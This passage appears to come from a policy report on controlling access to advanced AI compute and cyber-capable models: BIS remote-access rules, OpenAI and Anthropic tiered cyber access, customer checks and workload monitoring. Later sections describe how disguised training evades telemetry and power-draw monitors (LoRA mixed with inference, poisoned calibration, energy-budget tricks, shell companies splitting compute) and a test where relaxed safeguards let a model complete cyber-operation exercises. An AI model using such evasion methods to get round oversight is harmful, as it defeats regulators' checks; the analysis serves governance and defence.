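In the row with 700 of 1,200 chips, the rental is below the new threshold. But the subsidiary uses 58% of the data centre's compute, and BIS claims its 2023 rule already required a licence for shipments to data centres with such a tenant.

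### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

In the preamble to the new rule, BIS argues that the words "for an entity" in § 744.23 have always covered shipments made on a restricted-country company's behalf, as well as deliveries in which such a company was the final recipient or end user. Its two examples are shipments of chips that the company bought, directly or through someone else, and shipments to a data centre where the company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of total compute. BIS advises companies that have broken this rule to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

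The wording gives BIS some support, because "for" is broader than "to". If an operator orders 2,000 chips because a Chinese tenant has agreed to rent all of them, it is natural to say that the operator bought them for the tenant.

The provision's history weakens BIS's position. The 2023 provision contains no percentage, and it did not withdraw the earlier advice that computing services were outside the EAR. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the 2023 requirement as applying to exports "to" restricted-country companies, including those located elsewhere. The law firm alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) presents the guidance as confirming that this requirement survived BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Less than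 six months after issuing the guidance, BIS was describing the same requirement as also covering majority tenants.

Lawyers have questioned the new reading. The National Law Review analysis calls it retroactive, Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about past deployments as "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. A company that supplied a majority-Chinese data centre in 2024, after its lawyers approved the sale, now has to decide whether to report itself, and Katten suggests speaking to counsel before doing so.

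The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, might not authorize the new control. It lets BIS control the export and re-export of items and their transfer within a foreign country, but WilmerHale doubts that this clearly covers a foreign company's compute rental service. BIS can answer that it is still regulating the chips, since the EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use. An operator that stops renting chips to local banks and rents them to a Chinese AI developer instead has arguably made such a change.

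The argument is weaker for contracts that were already running. On 19 November, the same tenants kept using the same chips for the same purpose, so it is hard to identify any transfer. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. This may explain why the penalty for missing the deadline is a threat to restrict future exports. The threat could still be persuasive, because an operator that can no longer buy new US chips will soon have an outdated data centre.

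Courts may not settle these questions soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal rules. The questions would most likely reach a court if a company contested a BIS penalty.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Critics also argue that BIS itself had asked Congress for the power to regulate remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would amend the 2018 Act to cover remote access explicitly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access, over the internet or through a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. It attributes the bill's passage in the House partly to a perceived gap in BIS's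 powers. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently assuming it needed a change in the law, and Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority.

This does not prove that BIS lacked the power. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm authority they think they already have, since a clear statute is easier to defend in court. The bill is also broader than the rule because it is not limited to foreign data centres. It could cover the Chinese customer in Texas, whom BIS cannot reach by treating a rental as a transfer within a foreign country. BIS could therefore have believed, without contradiction, that it needed new authority only for US data centres. Still, the agency was telling Congress about a loophole, which makes it harder to argue that most large rentals to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023.

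The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if both chambers have not passed it when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Part of the disagreement over the Senate text is about how it defines cloud services. The definition matters because "items subject to the EAR" include much ordinary hardware and software as well as AI chips. Under a broad definition, BIS could regulate a foreign customer's use of hosted accounting software. A definition limited to renting raw computing power would avoid that, but might leave out a provider that trains a model for a customer without giving it direct use of the chips. Under either definition, BIS would have to write new regulations before its restrictions changed.

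### Ownership, use and security as criteria

The remote-access rule sorts customers mainly by corporate ownership rather than nationality. A Chinese citizen who runs an independent company in Singapore can rent as many chips as an operator will supply. If an American founds a company headquartered in Shanghai, the operator must obtain a licence once the company passes the threshold.

Ownership is a practical test of eligibility because a cloud provider can check it before the customer uses any chips, largely from company records and without inspecting code or data. The result usually remains valid for months. If the concern is that the Chinese government could demand a company's models or direct its research, the company's location matters more than its stated reason for renting compute.

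However, ownership is a poor guide to what a customer will do. The same rule applies to a Chinese AI laboratory with military contracts, a Chinese film studio rendering animation and a bank in Lebanon. It does not cover a company from an unrestricted country that wants to build cyberattack tools on its own behalf. Companies can also change their ownership or headquarters. Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A headquarters test can treat such a company differently after the move, even if its staff and products stay the same.

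Criteria based on use target the harm more directly. The May 2025 policy statement used this kind of criterion, based on whether a model would serve military intelligence or weapons programmes. The recommender exception is also based on use, and allows a company from a restricted country to rent a large cluster for one fairly harmless purpose. But a provider can verify use only by monitoring what runs on the chips, and the same chips can rank products during the day and train a language model at night. The purpose of a general-purpose model is also hard to determine in advance. A Chinese developer may honestly intend to build a coding assistant, and the army may adopt it a year later.

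Security criteria apply mostly to the operator. They might require it to guard its buildings, keep records of its chips and block unapproved users from logging in. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January, includes some of these criteria. One condition is that the recipient must run rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Such measures can keep out unapproved users, but they don't determine whether the operator should accept a tenant that openly declares it is Chinese.

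Nvidia has reportedly added a condition of its own, requiring data centres to earn at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers. This is close to the 50% line in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, but BIS asks whether a restricted-country company is the main user of the compute, while Nvidia's reported condition counts all Chinese customers together. If "business" means revenue, Chinese customers who pay low prices could use more than half the chips and the data centre would still meet the condition. Meeting Nvidia's condition would not be enough to satisfy the new rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to one Chinese company, which comes to 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the threshold.

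Ownership works best as a first filter for access to compute, because an operator can check it easily before the customer starts work. Use and security are better grounds for deciding whether an applicant should get a licence. Case-by-case review lets BIS decide on these grounds, for example by approving the film studio on condition that the operator monitors its workloads. BIS would help operators by publishing the safeguards that make approval likely. Without that guidance, a Malaysian operator can work out that it needs a licence for its Chinese tenant, but has little idea which safeguards to offer in its application.

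## Who may use restricted models through an API

A model developer can admit a customer and still block particular requests, whereas a cloud provider that rents out chips mostly has to accept or refuse a customer outright. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to offer their models at several levels of access, mainly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could help someone patch or exploit them.

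### One model, several levels of access

To restrict a model, developers train it to refuse clearly malicious requests and run classifiers, which are programs that scan the model's traffic for signs of misuse and can stop a request or send it to a fallback model. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, the developer can relax them for one account and keep them strict for everyone else. OpenAI also trains special versions of its models for its most trusted customers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which builds on the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol.

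According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic tested the effect of its access tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten exercises in planning and carrying out a cyber operation, each run five times per level of access. With the default safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest tier for verified defenders, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the next tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

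The version that ordinary customers use could therefore complete about two-thirds of these exercises without its safeguards. Anthropic ran the test itself. The results don't show how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work, or how well they stop someone who disguises an attack.

A developer can also give customers a model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's code, would run on the restricted model Mythos 5. The customer receives a list of flaws with suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack.

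### Applying to OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API, which required a government-issued ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* called this a "baby step", because criminals can hijack an account after its owner has passed the check. By October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* listed two kinds of check, and some products required both. A business gives its legal name, address and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. An individual shows a physical ID and, if asked, takes a selfie.

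Passing this check does not reduce refusals on security work. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber for that purpose on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme. OpenAI later added more tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber reserved for the highest. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a limited preview of that model's successor. By August the programme was part of a product suite called Daybreak, and OpenAI reorganised it that month into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds advanced vulnerability research and authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

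An individual, such as a freelance researcher who wants help taking malware apart, can apply only for Blue. As of mid-November 2026, she needs a paid plan, OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting and at least one hardware security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count. She must also be at least 18 and pass an identity check through the verification company Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the check as covering her ID, the usual know-your-customer (KYC) questions and signals such as the health of her device. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September to add a hardware key, but now gives the deadline as 1 October. If she later turns off the security setting, she can lose her approval and has to verify her identity again, with no guarantee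 of getting back in.

A company's administrator applies once for the whole organisation. OpenAI may ask about the company's security skills, planned work and the workspace it will use. Only businesses can apply for Red, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. After approval, the administrator must enable Daybreak for chosen staff or projects before they can use it. The company may use it only on systems that it owns or has explicit permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers.

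The two tiers also cover different models. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI offered Blue members fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. Red members got fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and could use GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Blue as offering GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, but OpenAI states that neither tier removes every safeguard.

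OpenAI keeps wide discretion over who gets access. It weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but it doesn't say how much each factor counts. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. Support staff can't override a failed verification or describe the checks behind it. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue members, apologised, and invited them to reapply under the current rules.

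### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic took the opposite approach, starting with a small group that it selected itself. Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, gave this group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

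Other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explained in July that approval allowed work with a legitimate defensive use, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it, but not ransomware or mass data theft.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged the two schemes into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set these terms as of 2 December:

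- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals prove their identity, and organisations also give their registration details. Applicants describe their security work and confirm that they use measures such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic aims to decide in two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but says that high demand is causing delays.
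- **Specialized Access** is for up to 25 users per organisation who test systems such as power grids and flight software. They must show that they have authority to test those systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

The evidence required for the Red Team tier depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. It also needs public information about its services and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must document its wider security programme, for example with an ISO certificate. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

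Anthropic now tells applicants less about refusals than it used to. On its July page, it acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. In October, it listed general grounds for refusal, including the legal environment in which an organisation works, the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. The December version has neither the form nor the list. Applicants may reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but they may not know what their first application lacked.

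The table compares the tiers as of late November and early December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Evidence | What it unlocks | Reasons or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults on a paid plan, and organisations | Individuals: ID check and hardware key. Organisations: details of their security work and intended use | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the newest models | No details of failed checks and no override by support; a retry only where OpenAI offers one |
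| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | As for organisations above, plus separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | As above |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of work, basic account security | Defensive work with Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | No appeal listed; may reapply after seven days |
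| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Credentials or test reports, background checks, stronger account security | Authorised attacks and exploit development | As above; keeps a lower tier if it qualifies for one |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Authority to test, and proof that the Red Team tier is too narrow | The fewest cyber restrictions | As above |

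Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026, according to Business Today. In biology, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program in its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), which offered vetted customers a less restricted model for work such as biodefence. Approval in one field does not carry over to another. Anthropic's cyber tiers, for example, leave its biology safeguards in place.

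### Ownership and location

Before any of these checks, the developer must be willing to serve the customer. Anthropic did not offer its services in China, but Chinese companies could reach them through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that the law there can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

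The ban is much stricter than the new BIS remote-access rule. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. The BIS rule wouldn't apply if the Singapore firm rented 700 H100s, but Anthropic's terms bar the firm from using Claude at all. Anthropic made this change on its own authority, and a company it excludes cannot apply for a licence.

OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports API access and may block accounts that use the API elsewhere. The list excludes China and Belarus but includes Afghanistan, even though its companies count as restricted under the BIS rule.

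### Do defenders gain from going first?

Both companies justify tiers by arguing that defenders should get the strongest tools before attackers do. Attackers can no longer exploit a flaw once the software maker has patched it and users have installed the patch, so giving defenders the best model first leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find later. This head start may be short. In June 2026, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

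CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partners' count comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, but organisations that answered may have found more than those that didn't.

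Developers had released only about 9,300 patches by then, roughly seven for every 100 vulnerabilities, although one patch can fix several. Anthropic had already said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. On 8 October, when it launched free scanning for open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It is also unclear how many of these flaws partners would have found with generally available models, or how many would have been discovered by attackers.

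The evidence shows that early access helps defenders find flaws, but not yet that it makes attacks less common. If patching is the bottleneck, who gets help with it matters a great deal. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and a large company with a better scanner can send them more reports than they can handle. Anthropic has responded with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and, in August, a $35 million fund of model credits, part of it for writing patches.

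### Large partners and their competitors

Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, and the security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Most of their smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic's emphasis on how many people an attack could harm is reasonable, since a patch to Windows or Linux also protects people outside the programme, but it also favours companies with a large market share. It is therefore unclear from the membership list whether Anthropic was favouring its business partners or choosing the software that mattered most.

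Findings initially stayed within the programme, so outsiders gained less from the partners' work. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had revised its terms to let partners share the findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

In the October merger, Anthropic moved the early members to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. A power company that applies now has to show that it needs to carry out high-risk attacks on critical systems, because Anthropic says operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Keeping existing members avoids interrupting their work, but two similar companies can have different access because Anthropic invited one of them in the spring.

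Companies that build security products have a more direct complaint, because they may use their approved access to protect themselves but need separate permission to serve customers. Anthropic began selling Mythos scans through Claude Security on 21 August and was also working with selected partners on their products. When it opened the merged programme on 6 October, other companies could only express interest in offering a product. By 2 December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products that keep customers from instructing the model or seeing its raw output. Products that let customers write their own prompts were still ineligible.

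Anthropic argues that Claude Security is safe because customers see only the results. A competitor's scanner built the same way should pose a similar risk, so this doesn't explain why Anthropic's product could go first. Anthropic can supervise its own product more easily, which might justify making competitors wait a while, but it also profits from the delay. OpenAI likewise bars Daybreak members from extending their access to customers, and refers members who want to do so to a partner programme.

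### Independent researchers

Neither company accepts individual applications for its offensive tiers. A bug bounty hunter, who earns rewards by reporting flaws, can use Anthropic's Defense tier to check whether a flaw is real, but would have to work for an approved organisation to develop exploits with Claude. This precaution is sensible to some extent, since an organisation has records to check and can supervise its staff. But it excludes skilled people who work independently, whatever their record.

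Applicants' experiences vary. A researcher writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) ran into Anthropic's blocks one morning and had approval three hours later. The newsletter concluded that applicants do best if they have public work tied to an organisation. On OpenAI's developer forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)* describes an applicant who passed the ID and selfie steps, then was rejected with no chance to retry. In another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an applicant blamed a lockout on the language of an ID document and learned that support staff couldn't reset the process. Both complaints concern the organisation verification that OpenAI requires for some of its models, not Daybreak itself.

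These are individual accounts, and people are more likely to post about a rejection than an approval. The programme pages don't show how many people apply or are rejected, so outsiders can't tell how common rejections are. There is better evidence for defenders' broader complaint that the models refuse their requests. Axios reported in August that many had met high refusal rates across frontier models, which is partly why the companies created these tiers.

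### Defenders abroad

Foreign defenders face extra barriers. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic involves the US government in its highest tier, so an electric utility abroad may need the approval of officials who have no duty to protect it.

The programmes also include organisations outside the United States. Organisations in more than 15 countries joined Glasswing in June, and NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, have reportedly received access to Mythos (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Anthropic said in October that it was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Most members known so far are large institutions, many of them in allied countries. A hospital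 in a country that neither company serves will benefit when Microsoft patches Windows, but its staff can't use the same models to check the hospital's own software.

### Reasons and appeals

Some of these problems would remain even if every decision were fair, because a developer can't limit access to a dangerous ability without turning some people away. Rejected applicants would be better off knowing why. Companies have a security reason to say little, since a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to pass next time. But a short reason, such as "we could not confirm your employer", would reveal very little and let an honest applicant correct the problem.

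Publishing approval rates by applicant type and country would also make it possible to test the claim that large partners get preference. An outside body could hear appeals, particularly from companies that compete with the developer. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent organisation with public and private members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic still decided who could join the lower two tiers.

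## Checking customers and monitoring their use

Entry rules work only if the gatekeeper can find out who customers are and notice when their use differs from what they described. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme that would require compute providers to do both.

### The Egan and Heim scheme

The scheme would apply to customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold number of total operations. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. That level would have covered only a handful of models.

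A company above the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and the names of its directors and board members. It would also name its beneficial owners and give each person's nationality, date of birth, home address and ID number. The provider would check these details against government registries. It would also ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublets it to.

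The next step is a risk rating. The government would define high-risk profiles, and providers would report customers who match them. Providers could check some of the suggested factors with a simple search, for example of US sanctions lists or the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. Other factors need judgement, such as large data flows to a country of concern, a director affiliated with a research institution there, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. An honest company could easily match one of these factors, so it is important that a match usually leads to a report and not an automatic refusal. However, if the source of a customer's money is unclear, the customer might have to explain it or lose access.

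After admitting a customer, the provider would keep checking for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It would also add up the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and a customer ran 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the warnings would come after about 146 and 234 days, and the customer would reach the threshold after about 293. With 50,000 chips, the second warning would come less than 12 days before the threshold. If the checks were still incomplete when the customer reached the threshold, the provider would have to end access.

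Providers would keep records of any compute above the threshold that they supplied or refused to supply, so that investigators could reconstruct events. The government could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules. Egan and Heim also wanted spot checks, fines for providers that deliberately ignored their duties, and perhaps rewards for employees who reported violations.

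The scheme is weakest against a customer that divides its work among several providers. Bank customers similarly split large sums into smaller ones when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information, although competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other. Private set intersection can help by letting two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. It finds a match only if both companies recorded the same identity, so a customer that rents through five seemingly unrelated shells would still escape detection unless the providers had traced the shell companies' common owner.

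### What a cloud provider can see

Providers can do most of this monitoring without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them about the information they collect. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | What it reveals | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Who is renting | Much of it |
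| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working on one job, and what kind | To some extent, by running the job less efficiently |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, in more detail | To some extent, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and what it learns from | Providers normally don't look |

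The second row is enough for what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, and about 1.0 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. The provider therefore knows the customer can't have trained a 10^26 FLOP model at that precision on those chips alone. It doesn't know whether the customer trained one large model or twenty small ones, or served a finished model to the public. Measurements of how busy the chips were give a closer estimate of the total operations, but don't show how the customer divided them between tasks.

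To tell whether a customer is training a large model or running inference, the provider has to classify the workload. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little to the internet. Inference varies more because users send more requests at some times than others. They suggested that providers collect labelled examples of workloads on the hardware they offer and ask each large customer to declare its work. Providers would then compare the declaration with the measurements and follow up when the result is uncertain.

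Heim and colleagues' evidence in 2024 came from ordinary computing jobs. Classifiers trained on a public dataset had reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of AI model, but researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and nobody had tried to disguise the jobs. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead to a report to the government.

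### Tests against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a harder test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers tried to disguise the training in 421 of those.

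Training leaves a trace in these readings because it involves more steps than inference. The model first computes an answer, as it does in ordinary use. It then works backwards through its layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first step. Finally, it updates the weights. A developer can spread this work out or mix it with other jobs but can't omit it.

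The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook other work for training in 3.06% of cases. The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to recognise them. To simulate an evader with a new disguise, they tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after training it on the other 19. It averaged 95.2% on these unfamiliar disguises, or 92.2% when they included evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. For those evaders alone, the detection rate fell to between 43% and 87%.

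The 43% case mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses little compute to train a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. This failure matters little for a threshold on large training runs, because nobody trains a frontier model from scratch with LoRA. It matters more if the aim is to stop someone from adapting an existing model, for instance to weaken its safety training. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread across several chips, but the largest group had eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

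All these results assume the readings are genuine. A customer who rents a machine usually can't alter what the provider's own software records, although the provider sees less if the customer controls all the software on the machine. A company that owns its data centre could send a regulator false readings. For that case, researchers have tried clamping a probe around the chip's power cable, where the company's software can't change the signal.

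Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then recorded 680 samples of training disguised in four ways. When trained on three of the disguises, the classifier detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was LoRA mixed with inference, which it detected 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%, though the researchers had designed the rule for that disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be very expensive on a frontier run.

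Both of these classifiers learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that compares a chip's activity with recordings of the work its operator declared and flags anything that looks different. Using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip raised false alarms that often, a cluster of 1,000 would produce more than 100 an hour. An inspector could reduce the number to investigate by responding only when many chips raise alarms together, as they would during a large training run.

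This method fails if the operator tampers with the calibration recording, which is meant to contain only permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm level so that about 5% of the windows in that recording would exceed it. If training makes up 5% of the recording, the alarm level rises until hidden training no longer triggers it. Adding 18 five-second windows of training, 90 seconds in total, to 340 other windows was enough. The monitor still detected training that ran openly, so an inspector who tested it that way would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs on the chip during calibration.

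A power meter is much less useful for measuring the amount of hidden computation than for identifying its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy used per operation varies with the number format and other choices the operator controls, so an operator can do its declared work with less energy and use the rest for something else. On Nvidia A100 chips, total energy use alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, a figure that can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule that the researchers built to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. Cloud providers rarely face this problem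 with tenants, since they can count chip-hours.

None of these experiments used a full data centre, and the distinction they test is only part of what a regulator may want to know. For example, a classifier result of "inference" can't show whether a customer qualifies for the recommender exception in the remote-access rule.

### The privacy objection

Cloud customers trust providers with trade secrets partly because providers promise not to look at them. If providers have to monitor how customers use their chips and report some customers to a government, customers may worry about who else will see the information. Heim and colleagues consider this a serious concern, especially for foreign customers. The United States, like China, can compel companies to share data, and they note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. European courts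 have also struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Customers that distrust the monitoring can move to a provider in a country with less oversight.

They reply that providers already hold the billing records and most of the technical measurements, and that only customers with access to very large clusters would be reviewed. Rahman and Tajdari add that their readings contain no weights, training data or application code.

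That reply is convincing for chip-hours and once-a-second readings, but weaker for detailed physical measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, so an inspector with a fast probe could learn more than whether a chip is training. Inspectors may not need such detail, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was almost as accurate after the sampling rate was cut by a factor of 256. A privacy rule could set a maximum sampling rate and require the inspector to delete recordings after classifying them.

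Confidential computing might allow more specific checks. It uses a protected area of the chip that hides code and data from the provider but can produce a signed statement about them, for example that the customer ran a required safety test. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this promising but not yet proven for such checks. It also makes it harder for a provider to inspect a suspicious job, so a regulator would need to decide in advance which statements to require.

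### Monitoring an API

Model developers generally combine three sources of information to monitor customers. The first is account signals, including payment details, location, the device and links to other accounts. The second is usage patterns, including the volume and timing of requests and changes in their subject. The third is the content itself, which automated classifiers scan before human reviewers look at the cases that seem most serious.

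Each source fills gaps in the others. The text of a request to explain malicious code may not show why the user is asking, but the request makes sense if the account belongs to a verified hospital security team that has been investigating an intrusion all week. Fifty new accounts may each look ordinary, but if they share a payment card and send near-identical requests through the night, they probably belong to one customer.

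Reviewers are necessary because abuse is rare, so most of the accounts a detection system flags can be honest. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and its system catches 95 of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag about 10,000 honest accounts, so fewer than one flagged account in 100 will be abusive. Suspending every flagged account would punish thousands of honest users. The developer can instead use the first flag to choose which accounts to review, and reserve stronger measures for cases that a reviewer confirms.

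If another company has built the model into its own product, the developer can ask that company to attach a code to each user's requests. The developer can then single out one user without learning the user's identity. If the developer sends a warning about a user, the company has to connect the code to a person and act on the warning.

The privacy argument is also harder here because much of a developer's monitoring depends on content, so it can't say that it never sees any. It can limit the intrusion by having software do the first scan, restricting what reviewers can open and deleting logs after a fixed period. Some business customers negotiate no-logging terms, which leave the developer little to examine if it later suspects misuse.

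### How well customer checks work

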